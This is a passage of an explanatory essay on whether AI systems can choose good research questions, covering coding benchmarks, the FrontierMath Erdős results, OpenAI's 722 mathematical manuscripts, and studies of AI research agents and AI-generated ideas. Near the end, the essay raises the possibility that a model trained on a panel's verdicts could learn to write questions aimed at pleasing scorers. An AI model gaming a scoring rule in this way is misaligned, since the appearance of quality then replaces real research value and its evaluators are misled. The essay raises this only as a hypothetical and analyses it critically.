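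IQ tests leave out questions this easy, so they would miss this weakness. However, Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, so the results exaggerate how often models fail on easy questions in general. The exam is also a poor guide to consistency in programming, which mostly involves text, because visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

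### Whether better scores brought better results

Results on the job improved as benchmark scores rose. While the best SWE-bench Verified scores rose from about half to about four fifths, METR's returning developers went from being slower with AI to probably being faster, and He's company doubled its output. In METR's review of AI-written code, maintainers generally accepted more of the newer models' work. The acceptance rate rose more slowly than the test scores, but the difference is within the margin of error when only the best models of their time are counted.

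It is harder to show that better models caused the gains at work. He and colleagues tried to measure the effect of three model releases on the company's output. As a check, they added an invented release in a month when no new model came out, and its apparent effect was as large as those of the real releases. Developers were using AI more every month, so they could not separate the effect of better models from the effect of more practice.

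Psychologists can estimate the criterion validity of an ability test from thousands of workers with different scores, but METR's maintainers compared only five models, and most developers at any one time use the same few. The evidence is good enough to say that SWE-bench scores and usefulness have risen together, but not to predict how much more useful a model will be if it scores ten points higher.

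METR's trial also measured only how AI affects work that people have already chosen. The developers listed their tasks before a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. In the follow-up, some developers said they now attempted different kinds of tasks because of what AI does well. A trial that times people on a fixed list of tasks can't show whether these new tasks were better things to work on.

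## AI and the choice of research questions

Scientists have more say in what they work on than programmers, who mostly do what customers and colleagues ask for. Much of a scientist's success depends on choosing well. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argued in *The Einstein AI model* (2025) that AI systems are poor at choosing research questions. He was responding to *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would soon fit a century of scientific discovery into five or ten years.

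Wolf argues that exams reward right answers, whereas science advances when people ask new questions. A model that excels in every exam might therefore still be a poor scientist. He calls today's models "yes-men on servers" because they are agreeable and seldom challenge accepted ideas. According to Fortune (2025), he said that mastering Go is impressive but inventing it was harder, and he compared asking an original scientific question to inventing a game.

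The commentator M.G. Siegler, in *Artificial Iconoclasts*, responds that AI may need a foil. A developer could try this by telling a second model to attack the first one's assumptions. One could also reply that science already has more good questions than scientists have time to answer. If AI answered those, Amodei's century of discovery might arrive early even if people supplied every question. Wolf could say that the biggest discoveries will answer questions nobody has asked yet, which is plausible but impossible to check in advance.

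### The 68 Erdős problems

Mathematics is a good field for seeing how well AI can answer other people's questions, because mathematicians keep long lists of problems. A website run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists 1,217 problems posed by Paul Erdős (1913–1996), of which 652 were still open in August 2026. Epoch AI asked Bloom to pick those he considered both important and difficult, and he chose 68.

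In the resulting benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, a model has $300 and 72 hours to prove or disprove each conjecture. It must write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check the reasoning. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 and that four other models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets, and it solved another three. This table covers all of Astra's attempts:

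| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 1 | disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| No. 74 | disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| No. 126 | proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| No. 548 | proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| No. 571 | proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| The other 63 | none | 0 of 172 | |

Astra succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts on five problems and in none of 172 attempts on the rest, so success depended far more on the problem than on luck. The cheapest solutions to the five cost about $1,600 in total, but Epoch AI spent over $220,000 on all the attempts. Knowing in advance which problems Astra could solve could have saved nearly all of that money. Root-Bernstein's definition of problem finding includes recognising which problems are tractable. The benchmark doesn't test this, because it gives the model every problem in turn.

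Astra disproved two conjectures, which counts slightly against Wolf's remark about yes-men. But the instructions allowed either result, so disagreeing with Erdős didn't take much boldness.

By the end of October, someone had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of those solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

### From 4,000 problems to 722 manuscripts

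On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. The company had widened its tests because the model's scores on existing mathematics benchmarks could hardly rise further, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

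According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI told reporters that nearly every paper was a response to one prompt given to one AI agent. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) quotes a line from the prompt telling the model that it was meant to resolve the problem even if the problem was "open", which makes this a very clear case of a posed problem.

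OpenAI's staff also chose which results to publish, picking those that seemed especially significant to them, according to Chip.pl's *OpenAI ma model, którego nie udostępnia. Rozpracował setki zagadnień z matematyki* (2026). The company hasn't revealed which problems the model failed to solve, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Dividing 372 by 4,000 (9%) doesn't give the model's success rate on open problems, because the model may have solved others that the staff found dull, and some of the published proofs may be wrong. Only 127 of the 372 come with a proof that a computer can check.

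The model must have made some choices of its own, because proving a hard theorem requires deciding which smaller statements to prove on the way. Some of the manuscripts also contain consequences of a main result or alternative proofs of it. Like the art students in Chicago, the model was finding problems within one that somebody else had posed.

Commercial rivalry led OpenAI to choose at least one of the larger problems. The company says it set its model to work on the Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars, only after hearing that Anthropic had solved one or more of them (Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*).

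### How mathematicians judged the results

Some mathematicians were astonished. One manuscript claims to prove a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Roberts's *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University as saying that a person who did this would instantly win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. According to thezvi, the release covers 90 of the 500 most important open problems in the field by one ranking.

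OpenAI soon withdrew three of the manuscripts. A senior mathematician who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems found it so unintelligible that he would have rejected it as a journal editor (Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock*, 2026). An advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings (International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*).

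First impressions of such work can also change quickly. OpenAI's earlier release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, presented results on problems that the company said had seen no progress for at least a decade. Scientific American reports that within days, experts who read the paper closely said two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent work without properly citing it.

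Even if every proof is correct, the praise is weak evidence of how well the model chooses problems. The model would deserve credit for the Riemann result, but the result would be important because mathematicians decided long ago that the Riemann hypothesis was important.

Many mathematicians also fear that this use of AI will leave the field with fewer good questions. After OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium problems in September, 28 Fields medallists published an open letter, which more than 8,000 colleagues have since signed. The medallists warned that companies that treat open problems as benchmarks may close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), says that even a rumour about someone's work can now set off a huge AI effort to "flatten" the problem before the original project reaches its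 full potential.

If they are right, mathematicians find some of their best questions by struggling with older ones, and finding questions is harder to separate from solving them than Wolf's comparison with Go suggests. There is some evidence that AI solutions can also lead to new questions. OpenAI says that its model's disproof of another Erdős conjecture in May has already inspired further work, though the company has an interest in saying so.

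Choosing a research question has become riskier for people, too. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, suggested that the October release had wiped out some young mathematicians' research programmes, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*. A doctoral student now has to guess whether a problem is important and tractable, and whether a model will solve it first.

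### Two research questions and six days

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about research judgement. The researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a table of data differs from what a model is used to.

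Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and a separate allowance for experiments. The papers' authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, then graded the results as they would conference submissions.

The agents did all the engineering, including repairing faulty machines. They also reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote two complete papers. The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Twelve of the study's co-authors had made forecasts beforehand, and most had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, which didn't happen.

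People had posed both questions, but the agents still had to choose what to try and when to give up. Their first hypotheses were much like the researchers' own, so they could think of sensible directions. They were much worse at deciding which to pursue. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on one method after 5. The other agent tried a few signals without success and concluded that no signal of that kind could work, which one of the researchers called "a huge leap". Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

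The agents even had a foil of the kind Siegler suggests, in the form of AI reviewers that criticised draft after draft and raised many of the faults the authors later found. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when the criticism called for a different approach. They also gave the most serious faults no more weight than the minor ones.

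The sample is tiny. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own ways of answering the question. The scores were so low that any such bias probably didn't decide the outcome. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model failed in much the same ways. They haven't yet tested newer models.

### AI ideas before and after the experiments

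The agents in that study didn't choose their questions. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) came closer to testing that choice. In an earlier study, experts in language technology had rated an AI system's ideas for research projects higher than people's, without knowing which were which. Si and colleagues tested whether the AI's ideas also led to better research.

They recruited 43 researchers and randomly gave each one an idea to carry out, 24 from the AI and 19 from experts. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the work and wrote a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from. All scores are out of 10:

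| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI's ideas also finished with lower scores, but with so few projects, that difference could be due to chance. The AI's early lead disappeared, but the study doesn't establish whether its ideas were worse.

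Some of the AI's ideas were impractical to test as written. Six called for human judges, such as native speakers of several languages, and the researchers replaced the judges with automatic scoring to save time and money. The conclusions were the same without these six ideas. More often, reviewers of the original ideas had assumed that a method would work, and the experiments showed that it didn't.

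How the AI system picked its ideas may also have contributed. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the system produced 4,000 rough ideas for each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. If a system picks the most attractive of 100 ideas, and attractiveness correlates at only 0.2 with how well an idea turns out, the winner will look about 2.5 standard deviations better than the average idea. It will turn out only 0.5 standard deviations better (0.2 × 2.5), so a large drop is almost inevitable. Experts also discard their weaker ideas, but probably from a much shorter list and with some experience of what tends to work.

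The scores before and after the experiments were only weakly correlated for most measures, and the AI's most exciting ideas tended to lead to the less exciting papers. This is as much a finding about the experts who rated the ideas as about the AI. All the ideas were for new ways of prompting language models, and they came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now several generations old.

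### Success at goals that people set

AI systems have done much better research when people gave them a goal and a way to measure progress. Kirgis and colleagues list several projects in which agents outperformed people at a fixed task, such as training a small language model as quickly as possible. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) report in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that AI methods also did well at a goal people had set.

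OpenAI similarly announced in *Research acceleration* in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, while people still set the company's research priorities. This may be because the systems can't set them, or because the company doesn't want to hand that job over.

This division of labour could still speed up science a great deal. Kirgis and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much progress in AI depends on open-ended research and how much on improving a known measure step by step.

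### Why the choice of problem is hard to score

The worth of a question often becomes clear only after many years. Some of Erdős's problems became central to whole fields, while many others attracted little attention and turned out to be easy. A tester can't avoid this delay by asking a current model which questions were worth asking in 1950, because the model's training data includes what happened next.

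Experts who judge sooner than that often disagree. Bloom, who helped choose another set of open problems for Epoch AI, says that even the people who chose those problems differ widely in their mathematical tastes. NeurIPS twice had two committees review the same papers, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that about half of the variation in scores was subjective. Even a perfect test of research judgement would therefore correlate with those scores at only about 0.7.

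Another difficulty is that a fixed scoring rule turns the choice of questions back into a posed problem. If a benchmark gives a model one point for every question that a panel considers important, the model's task is to write questions the panel will like. Hiding the rule, as ARC-AGI-3 does, doesn't change this, because the player then has to work out what the designer wanted. Scientists have a similar problem when they write proposals to please a grant committee, but a committee sees only a few proposals from each scientist, whereas a developer could train a model on the panel's verdicts until it wrote little except questions the panel liked.

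### Proposed measures

Expert ratings are the simplest option. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a benchmark that sorts open problems into tiers of significance based on mathematicians' opinions, so one can say that a model solved something important. Experts could rate a model's own questions in the same way, although the results of Si and colleagues suggest that such ratings poorly predict what the questions will lead to.

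*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) instead compares the whole range of ideas that models produce with the range found in papers by people. This can reveal that a model keeps returning to a few themes, which rating ideas one at a time would miss. But ideas can resemble published research without being good, and a question that nobody else had thought of would count as a departure from the human pattern, so Wolf's Einstein might do badly on this measure.

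Si and colleagues suggest training models to predict how well an idea will work before anyone carries it out, using papers whose results are known. Such predictions have definite answers, so they are easy to score. But journals publish few failures, so the models would have few examples of failed ideas to learn from. OpenAI has unusually good data for such a test because it knows which of its 4,000 problems the model could solve, but it would have to publish the failures.

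An AI system that predicts success well could still be bad at choosing what to work on. If one idea has a 90% chance of a tiny improvement and another has a 5% chance of opening up a new field, the first ranks higher on chance of success, but a good scientist might well choose the second. It would be fairer to use prediction to test only how well a system judges tractability. For example, if Astra had estimated its chance of solving each of the 68 Erdős problems before attempting them, its results would have shown at once how accurate those estimates were.

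The most convincing test would give people and AI systems the same resources, let them choose their own questions, have other researchers carry out their proposals, and wait to see what came of the work. The study by Si and colleagues is the closest anyone has come to this, but it set the topics in advance, took about 4,400 hours of researchers' time, and ended with the first reviews. Waiting longer would show more about how good the ideas were, but by then the models that proposed them would be long out of date.
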